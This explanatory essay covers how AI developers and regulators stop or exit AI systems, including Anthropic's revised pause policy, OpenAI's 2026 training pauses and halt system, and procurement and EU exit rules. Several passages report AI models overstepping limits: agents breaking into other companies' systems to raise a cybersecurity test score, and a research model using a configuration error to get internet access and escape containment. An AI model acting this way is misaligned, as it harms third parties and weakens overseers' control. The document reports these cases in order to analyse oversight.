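GPT-4o was hard to withdraw because people had come to rely on it. A frontier developer that stops training an unreleased model has no such users, and it can halt its own computers in under a minute. But its rivals may keep training, and the developer writes, interprets and can rewrite the rule for when to stop. In 2026, events at Anthropic and OpenAI tested such rules.

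### From forecast to required response

To set a capability threshold, a developer forecasts which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and decides which safeguards such a model would need. It then tests new models for signs of those abilities. If a model scores high enough, someone with authority declares that it has reached the threshold, and the company must add the safeguards or stop until they are ready. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds of this kind in nine companies' policies.

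OpenAI describes two capability levels in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with *High* capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability could open new routes to such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

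A capability threshold is a kind of exit criterion, but it is much harder to measure than the time a clerk spends checking letters. People also have to decide whether a model has reached it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. Unless the board intervenes, the final decision is therefore made by the company's leaders, who have the most to lose from a delay.

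### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

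*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described Anthropic's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But it made the ASL-3 security safeguard easier to meet, by no longer requiring it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. These insiders are employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model needed it.

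On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. They explain that the old policy set out safeguards for each capability level that would keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not provide them. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports and a safety roadmap. Anthropic now promises to delay development only when it believes both that it is leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

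Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, since tests often showed that a model was near a threshold but not whether it had crossed it. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company could not build some of the strictest safeguards without outside help. Finally, it thought that pausing would achieve little while competitors continued, the reason PC Gamer stressed.

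The Opus 4 decision had already shown that the ambiguity is a real problem, but ambiguity alone does not justify dropping the pause. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could stop because of that doubt, just as Anthropic added safeguards because of it in 2025. Only the argument about competitors explains why stopping had become the wrong response. The narrower promise also depends on Anthropic's judgment of its own position relative to its rivals, whose unreleased models it cannot see.

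Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Still, a reader of the executive summary of version 2.2 could easily have thought the commitment was unconditional.

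### Competition as a reason to continue

In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers each rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 4. One developer's ratings might look like this, and the other's would mirror them.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
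| **Developer pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer continues** | 4 | 1 |

The developer is better off continuing whatever the rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

This is persistence without any attachment to past choices. For a company that stops alone, the exit rule's X includes the customers, staff and investors it would lose to rivals. X may be so large that continuing is correct for the company but bad for everyone else. As in the last years at Shoreham, replacing the chief executive would not help. A remedy has to lower X, for instance a law that applies to every developer.

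The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to continue. A company has to guess how close its rivals are, and Schultze and colleagues found that people judge ambiguous evidence more favorably when it supports a choice they have already made. The table also exaggerates the problem. A two-week pause sets a company back much less than a two-year one, and both companies paused briefly in 2026 without waiting for the other to agree.

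Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those employers soon take more interest in it. This may work well for practices that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to work for a long pause, which would give customers a reason to leave. Amodei accepts that a race to the bottom is also "very real", and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

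In 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its rules that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than an unexplained revision because outsiders know in advance what to look for. But if every company had the same exception, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

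### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed evidence that problems had already begun. In July its agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release and that its staff had described slower testing during security upgrades. Eleven days later the company disclosed a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning* for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and the developer's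 software rewards good results. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI* that it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller-scale training continued.

This is fairly close to what the framework required. OpenAI treated doubt about the Critical threshold as a reason to improve safeguards during development. But the incident, the doubts about Astra and growing political pressure all came within a few weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold alone would have led to a pause.

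A second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company promised to resume only when "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

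OpenAI made its most lasting change when it restarted. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's frontier models no longer have internet access during training. This could make them worse at work that depends on the live web, but it prevents a class of accidents and is easy to check. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI adds that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that each model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

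OpenAI also described a central system for halting models in *Control Room*. The system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is also designed to stop the models if Control Room breaks down. That feature matters because a stopping mechanism had failed in the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

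The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. Fortune (2026) describes procedures that OpenAI announced in August, under which automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Safety and security staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they must pause the run. An intervention could therefore take an hour, and the halt itself would account for about 1% of it. Most of the delay in the GPT-4o rollback was also outside the technical step.

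The best feature of the August procedure is that an alarm stops training unless staff can show that it is false. With a capability threshold, the company normally continues until someone declares that a model has reached it, so doubt and disagreement favour continuing. But the August procedure covers only behaviour that the monitors detect, and it pauses only one run. Leaders still decide when to restart, and by what standard.

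### A threshold met on expectation

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. It would be met if the training of the world's most capable model advanced as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about a thousandfold in one year. Either observed or projected growth could meet it, and the current policy also accepts either.

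On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The announcement was in its amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Five days earlier, METR had published an assessment based on access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

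METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic had already passed the threshold on observed progress, because it covers a particular kind of task and compares it with a period when progress was already fast. The public also can't properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. But the review does show that if a company reports on its own progress and underestimates it, a trigger based on observed progress will come late even though the rule has not changed.

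A rule based on observation also starts the response late, because the ability must already exist to be observed. Suppose a model's score on some dangerous task doubles every four months, and the safeguards take six months to build. If a company waits for the threshold and keeps training, the score will grow to about 2.8 times the threshold before the safeguards are ready. To have them ready in time, the company would have to start when the score was about 35% of the threshold. If progress then speeds up to one doubling every two months, the same early start gives only three months' warning. An acceleration like the one METR estimated can therefore leave too little time to build safeguards, even if the warning level was cautious when it was set.

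Forecasts can give a company more time to act than observations do, but they depend more on judgement. A company can put off an expected threshold by forecasting slower progress, and nobody can show that the forecast was wrong until it is too late to act. The company may also act too early and spend months on safeguards for a model that turns out to be harmless. Outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast, provided they see the data.

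Letting either a forecast or a measurement trigger the rule is better than relying on one, because a company may measure a jump it failed to foresee, or expect one that its poor tests miss. That helps only if someone besides the company can invoke the rule. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. Evaluators with such access can publish a different estimate from the company's, as METR did, but the company still decides whether its threshold applies.

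Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause more than eight months before it made its declaration. Older versions of its policy committed the company to stop if it met a threshold without the required safeguards, while version 3.0 leaves much more to its leaders' discretion.

### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company now wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few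 months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated a much smaller effect. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

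Starting a training run six weeks late can delay the finished model by less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. Suppose a run takes twelve weeks, and better methods make training 4% more efficient each week. A run that starts six weeks late can use methods that are about 27% more efficient, so it needs about nine and a half weeks to produce the same model and finishes three and a half weeks late. The delay to dangerous capabilities may be even shorter, because they may depend more on later models and on experiments that continued throughout.

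Both estimates can be right, since Amodei was measuring how much the delay sets Anthropic back in a close race, and the AI Futures Project was measuring how much longer it gives the world to prepare. A delay can set the company back a lot and still do little to slow the technology. Its main benefit may be better security for the model's weights and better training, which the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure.

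Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's decisions, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. In the group's model, keeping to this wait during a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which a company might find hard to keep to. Still, they suggest that slowing the use of models in research delays AI progress more than postponing a single training run does.

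The two sides also disagree about the aim. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because Amodei's promise to stop depends on that belief, and he has not named a result that would change his mind.

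| Pause | Length | What stopped | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in August 2026 | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment by January |

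None of the three had a published, measurable condition for restarting. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI did not announce the September restart until 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some work after its own security incidents earlier in the year, and had resumed most of it under new safeguards by the start of September.

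### Learning from evidence or loosening the rule

Supporters of Anthropic's revisions can argue that the company was learning. In 2023 nobody knew how to measure dangerous capabilities well, and a promise based on poor measurements may make a company stop work on a harmless model and let it continue with a dangerous one. If leaders already know they won't stop alone, keeping the promise in the text would only mislead people who rely on it. Anthropic has also taken on new burdens since February by letting in outside evaluators who have publicly contradicted it and by delaying a major training run when no incident had forced it to.

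Critics can point out that Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard, and dropped its promise to pause in the same year that it met a major threshold. It could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not stop, since that is the obvious objection to any promise to pause unilaterally. A rule does little to constrain a company that relaxes it whenever compliance becomes burdensome, even if each revision comes with a sensible explanation.

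The evidence supports the critics' view of the written rules and, to some extent, the supporters' view of the companies' conduct. The pause commitment ended before it was tested at a threshold. But both companies stopped valuable work in 2026, which is more than a cynic would have predicted. These pauses were all short, and some research continued during at least two of them. It is unknown whether either company would accept a pause long enough to make it lose its position.

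Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". OpenAI moved some way towards this on 28 September, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It said full *safety cases* (structured arguments backed by evidence) were an aspiration for now.

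The timing and direction of a company's rule changes can help show whether it is learning or merely loosening its rules. A company that is learning should sometimes tighten a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it, and should be able to name the evidence that changed its mind. OpenAI's ban on internet access passes this test because the company made training harder for itself after a specific failure. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause passes less clearly, since the main new fact was that its competitors had kept going. The restart planned for January will be another test. If Anthropic's outside evaluators define satisfactory progress in writing beforehand, they can report whether the company restarted because it had met that standard or because six weeks had passed.

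## Procurement and financial rules that require a way out

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules for stopping and can rewrite them. Agencies and banks that buy AI have less freedom, because procurement officials and financial regulators have begun to require them to have a way out of the systems they use. Such a rule lowers the exit cost, X, if it makes a supplier hand over data in a usable form, keep the old system running during a move, or pay for part of the removal. Requiring only a written statement that exit is possible does not change X.

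### The GSA clause from March to October 2026

GSA, which had negotiated the one-dollar AI deals, issued a draft contract clause for AI on 6 March 2026, the same day the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have written the Pentagon's position in its dispute over Claude into ordinary government contracts. It would have let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of its supplier's own policies. It would also have banned foreign AI.

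The paragraph on portability would have done most to make leaving easier. It required suppliers to use open formats, not proprietary ones that made an agency dependent on them, and to provide tools for exporting conversations, documents and knowledge bases in a form that another system could read and rebuild. The draft also gave the government ownership of its prompts and of any workflows a supplier built for it. Claude had been slow to replace more because of prompts and workflows like these than because of the model itself.

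Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the revision removed the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals. It also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a requirement to use American models as much as possible.

GSA released the final text of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, at the end of September. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the text included changes some industry groups had asked for and would take effect on 19 October. GSA issued the clause as a *class deviation*, which lets an agency apply a new clause before finishing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).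 According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include the clause in its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on 6 November.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the new model before the old one goes | Reasonable efforts, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor ones) | The same |
| Notice that a change has made the system worse | Within seven days of identifying it | The same |
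| Tools for the government's own tests | The supplier must provide them | The supplier must make its best efforts |
| Suspending the system | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after the government ends a contract for cause | Reasonable costs, if the supplier broke rules on truthfulness and political neutrality | At most 25% of the order's value |

### Notice, successor models and tests

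The 30-day window is the clause's most practical term because it lets an agency run the same tasks through the old and new models and compare failures, speed and cost before losing the old one. But Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access.

The window also helps mainly with staying with the same supplier. It makes moving from one of the supplier's models to the next less risky, which raises S, the value of staying, but doesn't change the cost of moving to a competitor. An agency can use the month to test competitors as well, if it has access to their models and a set of tests ready to run. Zava says that a customer without its own tests can only wait for the evaluation window to close.

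The seven-day notice covers changes that reduce a system's performance, truthfulness or safeguards, and it must describe the harm the supplier found. The supplier has seven days from identifying the problem to send the notice, so the notice doesn't give advance warning. If a problem were as short-lived as the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the notice could arrive after the problem had ended. Suppliers also don't have to report problems they never find because they didn't test for them.

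The government's right to run its own tests deals with that weakness, because an agency does not have to wait for the supplier to find the fault. The tests cover the system as staff use it, which matters because a model can behave differently once a supplier adds its own instructions and search tools. If an agency also runs the same tests on competitors' systems, it has evidence for both S and L, the value of the best alternative. The final clause weakened the right a little by requiring the supplier only to make its best efforts to provide the tools for the tests.

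All these duties are weaker when the supplier does not own the model. An integrator that builds a service on another company's model has five business days to pass on a retirement notice, and must then make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava is a current example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. An integrator that took all five business days would leave the agency about 54 days. If the developer gave only 15 days' notice, as ChatGPT users got before GPT-4o's final retirement, the agency would have about eight.

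OpenAI was due to shut down its testing service on 30 November too. An agency that had built its tests there would have had to rebuild them just when it needed them.

### Who pays for the removal

Only the clause's term on removal costs shifts part of the exit cost to the supplier. If an agency ends a $200,000 order because the supplier broke the contract, and removing the system costs $120,000, the supplier pays at most $50,000. If the agency leaves because a competitor is better or because its own forecast was wrong, it cannot claim removal costs under this term.

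The 25% cap is least useful where the first price was lowest. On a one-dollar order it is 25 cents, no matter how many tasks the agency has since connected to the system. Basing the cap on the order's normal price, or on the supplier's own estimate of the removal cost, would avoid this problem.

When a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and custom work, including specially trained versions of the model and all backups, unless the agency tells it otherwise in writing. Deletion protects confidential information, but it can also destroy what the agency needs to continue with another supplier. Before deletion begins, the agency should export everything and check that another system can read it. It should also check that its contract includes a right to export, because Zava discusses the final clause's terms on testing, notice and deletion but lists no such right.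 Even with that right, an agency usually can't take a specially trained version of a supplier's private model to a competitor.

The right to suspend the system "at any time" removes a legal obstacle to stopping, but an office with no one left who can do the work by hand will hesitate to use it. Because the clause is a contract term, it binds suppliers but does not require the agency to keep two clerks practised in the manual work, estimate its exit cost or agree next year's price before it starts using the system.

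### What the suppliers objected to

The best objection came from companies in the middle of the supply chain. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors only integrate or use somebody else's model. They can't make the developer change its standard terms or reveal how the model works, so the June draft would have made them liable for things beyond their control. The trade association wanted protection for contractors whose model provider refused to cooperate.

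The final clause partly does this. For example, it requires integrators to pass on retirement notices, but not to promise that the old model will stay available. That is fair to the integrator, which cannot keep running a model it does not own. But the agency remains just as dependent, and nobody is obliged to reduce that dependence. It would be better to require the integrator to show, before winning the contract, that its service also runs on a second model, which it can do without the first developer's help.

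Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final version but still thought that parts of it could keep technology companies out of the government market. That would partly defeat the clause's purpose, because an agency with fewer suppliers to choose from has a lower L and less reason to leave a bad one. Nobody can measure this effect yet, because the clause came into force only weeks ago.

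### Two memoranda from the White House budget office

GSA's clause binds suppliers, while two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 bind agencies. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so they would not have applied to Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Memorandum M-25-21 covers *high-impact AI*, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for such systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply. If a system does not meet these practices, the agency must safely stop using it.

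This is a real stopping rule, and a similar one could have helped in Australia, where Human Services rolled out Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating its pilot. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The more an agency depends on a system, the easier that is to argue. An agency can therefore use lock-in, which it may have created itself, as a legal ground for keeping a system that has not met the minimum practices. It must report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries of them, so outsiders can at least see how often they are granted.

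The deadline has already moved once. A 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration, M-24-10, required agencies to meet similar practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, and allowed extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 replaced it and set a deadline 16 months after the original one. Agencies also report on their own compliance, through published plans and yearly lists of their AI uses. These documents can show that an agency has a procedure, but to show that it works, the agency would have to name a useful system it had switched off because of the procedure and report how long that took.

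M-25-22 directs agencies buying AI to guard against dependence on one supplier, with terms on matters such as moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. It applies to new solicitations from about the start of October 2025, and to renewals after that date.

GSA's clause is the clearest evidence of how long agencies took to turn M-25-22 into contract language. The March draft cites the memorandum, but the final clause took effect more than a year after the memorandum began to apply. By then many agencies had already taken up the near-free AI offers. An earlier clause would have helped, because portability costs far less to agree on before staff have built anything than to add afterwards. M-25-22 also sets no fine for an agency that signs a weak contract, and no outside body has to test whether the promised transfer works.

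### European rules for banks and cloud providers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other financial businesses. If a firm relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function, it must have an exit plan for that service. A hosted AI model can count as such a service. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The firm's contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during an adequate transition period.

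DORA requires firms to have "sufficiently tested" these plans and to review them regularly. It is the only rule discussed here that requires a test of the exit itself, but its wording permits a weak one. Managers who talk through a plan in a meeting may find a missing contact or licence, but they will not learn how many weeks it takes to rebuild the prompts. They could find that out by moving one real function to another supplier for a few days, at much greater expense. DORA lets firms scale the effort to their size and risks.

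The duty also depends on how a firm classifies each function. An assistant that drafts routine letters is unlikely to support a critical function in its first month. It may do so two years later, once it sorts the post and reads the case database, but by then the firm would be planning a much more expensive exit. A firm could avoid this by reviewing the classification each time it gives the assistant another task.

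An exit plan that would work for one bank can fail if many banks rely on the same alternative. If ten banks use one AI supplier and all name the same competitor as their alternative, each plan can pass when tested alone, but the competitor may not have the capacity to take on all ten banks at once. DORA requires firms to consider how easily they could replace a supplier, and European supervisors oversee the technology companies they designate as critical to the financial system.

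The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes providers of cloud services in the EU responsible for helping customers switch. A customer can't be required to give more than two months' notice, and the provider must then help complete the move within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months, about as long as the Pentagon needed to remove Claude. The provider must also give the customer relevant information for its exit plan and allow at least 30 more days to retrieve data. Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge only what the switch costs it. From that date, it can't charge for switching, including for transferring the data out.

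These duties lower X directly, but they are strongest for basic computing power and storage, where the old provider must help the customer get equivalent results from a new one. Providers of finished software need only offer open interfaces and export the customer's data in a usable format. A hosted AI model will usually fall under these weaker duties, and its provider can keep its trade secrets, including the model. The Act also exempts services built mainly for one customer from some of its duties, although these services can be the hardest to leave. It does not ban proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

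| Rule | Who must comply | What they must prepare | Must they test the exit? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Suppliers of AI through GSA contracts | Successor access, tools for the agency's tests, deletion of data | No | Suspension, termination, and removal costs up to 25% of the order |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Evidence that high-impact AI meets minimum practices | No | The agency must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver |
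| M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Contract terms against lock-in | No | No fine |
| DORA | Financial firms | Exit plans, alternatives and a transition period for critical functions | Yes | National regulators decide; critical suppliers that obstruct EU overseers face daily payments of up to 1% of daily turnover |
| Data Act | Cloud providers | Contract terms, export of data and help with switching | No | Each member state decides |

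### Which part of the exit cost the rules reach

Rules on data and fees can still leave a customer locked in. Suppose replacing an office's AI system would cost $120,000: $5,000 for transferring data, $25,000 for testing and approving the replacement, $60,000 for rebuilding prompts and connections, and $30,000 for retraining and lost output. A better system would be worth only $95,000 more to the office than its present one, so the office keeps the one it has.

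Abolishing transfer charges lowers X to $115,000. If the office already has its own tests, and they halve the cost of testing and approval, X falls to $102,500, but the office is still locked in. If it has also kept its prompts and workflows in a form other models can use, and this halves the cost of rebuilding, X falls to $72,500 and leaving becomes worthwhile.

Real proportions will differ, but the Pentagon's experience suggests that rebuilding can be the largest item, and the rules address it least. The Data Act covers the first item, and GSA's clause helps with the second if the agency has prepared tests. M-25-22 and GSA's March draft address rebuilding on paper, though an open format guarantees only that another system can read a prompt, not that another model will respond to it equally well. DORA may help most with rebuilding, because a bank that ran a serious test would see how much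 of it was needed and have a reason to simplify its connections before it had to move. None of these rules helps much with retraining unless staff sometimes use the alternative.

By this measure, the Data Act and the GSA clause lower exit costs, but mostly the smaller ones. M-25-21 and M-25-22 mainly require documents, and their effect depends on what agencies do with those documents. DORA also starts by requiring a document, but a firm that tests it honestly will learn whether it is accurate.

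### Chinese open-weight models

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by using an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The organisation can run the model on its own computers or choose between hosting companies. The developer can't raise the price of a copy the organisation already has, change how it behaves or retire it. GPT-4o's users could have kept the model if OpenAI had published its weights, and an agency that had trained a version for its own work could keep it after the contract ended.

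The Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives see a different kind of dependence, on Chinese open-weight AI models. Their report of 20 November 2026, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, found that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

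Both views can be right because they concern different reasons for leaving. Open weights protect a company if its supplier withdraws the model, but not if a government orders the model's removal. They may make such an order harder to carry out. A company that pays for a hosted model has a contract and a monthly bill showing who uses it, whereas engineers can copy a free model into many products without anyone keeping a list. The company would also have to repeat the changes that made the model useful, such as extra training on its own data, on any replacement.

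Removal may take less time than the forecast of "years", since the Pentagon replaced Claude faster than an outside forecast had suggested. But the Pentagon was one organisation with a deadline, while the House chairs are concerned with a whole economy, where removal isn't complete until the slowest company finishes. They also have a reason to expect slow removal, since it strengthens their case for acting now. A single company may be able to replace one open model with another fairly quickly if the same software can run both, and more quickly still if American developers offer a model of similar quality. Building up such models, as recommended, would lower X for everyone, whether or not Congress adopts the ban.

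GSA's clause already makes Chinese open-weight models awkward to use in federal work. Prime contractors do not have to pass its foreign-control requirements down to developers of *fully open* models, who also publish their training data and code, but Will reports that models with only published weights get no exemption. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, had called the June draft's version of this duty unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked for a phased timetable (PSC 2026). A developer that posts its model online may have neither a contract with the company using it nor a reason to sign one.

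The distinction makes sense for security, because published weights alone do not reveal what a developer trained a model to do. It makes less sense as protection against lock-in, because a customer needs the weights to keep a model running but seldom needs the training data. An agency that excludes open-weight models for security reasons may end up more dependent on a few companies that can change or retire their models at any time. An agency that allows them should at least record where each copy runs and what staff have built on it, so that it can find them all if it is later ordered to remove the model.

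## Writing exit criteria that hold

A contract or regulation can make a system easier to leave, but somebody still has to notice that the forecast has failed and act on it. An exit criterion specifies in advance when to act. Managers in experiments have written such criteria and then ignored them, so a useful criterion has to be hard for its author to ignore when they would rather continue.

### What a way out is worth

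Suppose an organisation gains £10 million from a deployment if its forecast is right and loses £6 million if the forecast is wrong, and the forecast has a 60% chance of being right. If the organisation cannot exit, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6, or £3.6 million.

If a review shows that the forecast was wrong once the deployment has lost £1 million, and leaving costs another £1 million, the organisation loses £2 million instead of £6 million. Having this option to leave raises the expected value by £1.6 million, to £5.2 million, even though the organisation will probably never use it.

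At the time of the review, a failing deployment would lose another £5 million if it continued. Once exiting costs more than that, staying is cheaper even though everyone knows the forecast was false. The deployment is then locked in, the review is too late to help, and the expected value falls back to £3.6 million.

| Loss before the review | Exit cost | Best choice if the forecast was wrong | Expected value |
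|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £1 million | Leave | £5.2 million |
| £1 million | £4 million | Leave | £4.0 million |
| £1 million | £6 million | Stay | £3.6 million |
| £3 million | £1 million | Leave | £4.4 million |
| £3 million | £4 million | Stay | £3.6 million |

If exiting costs £4 million, it is still possible after an early review but not after a late one. Exit costs also tend to grow with time, so a delay can do more damage than the lost money alone.

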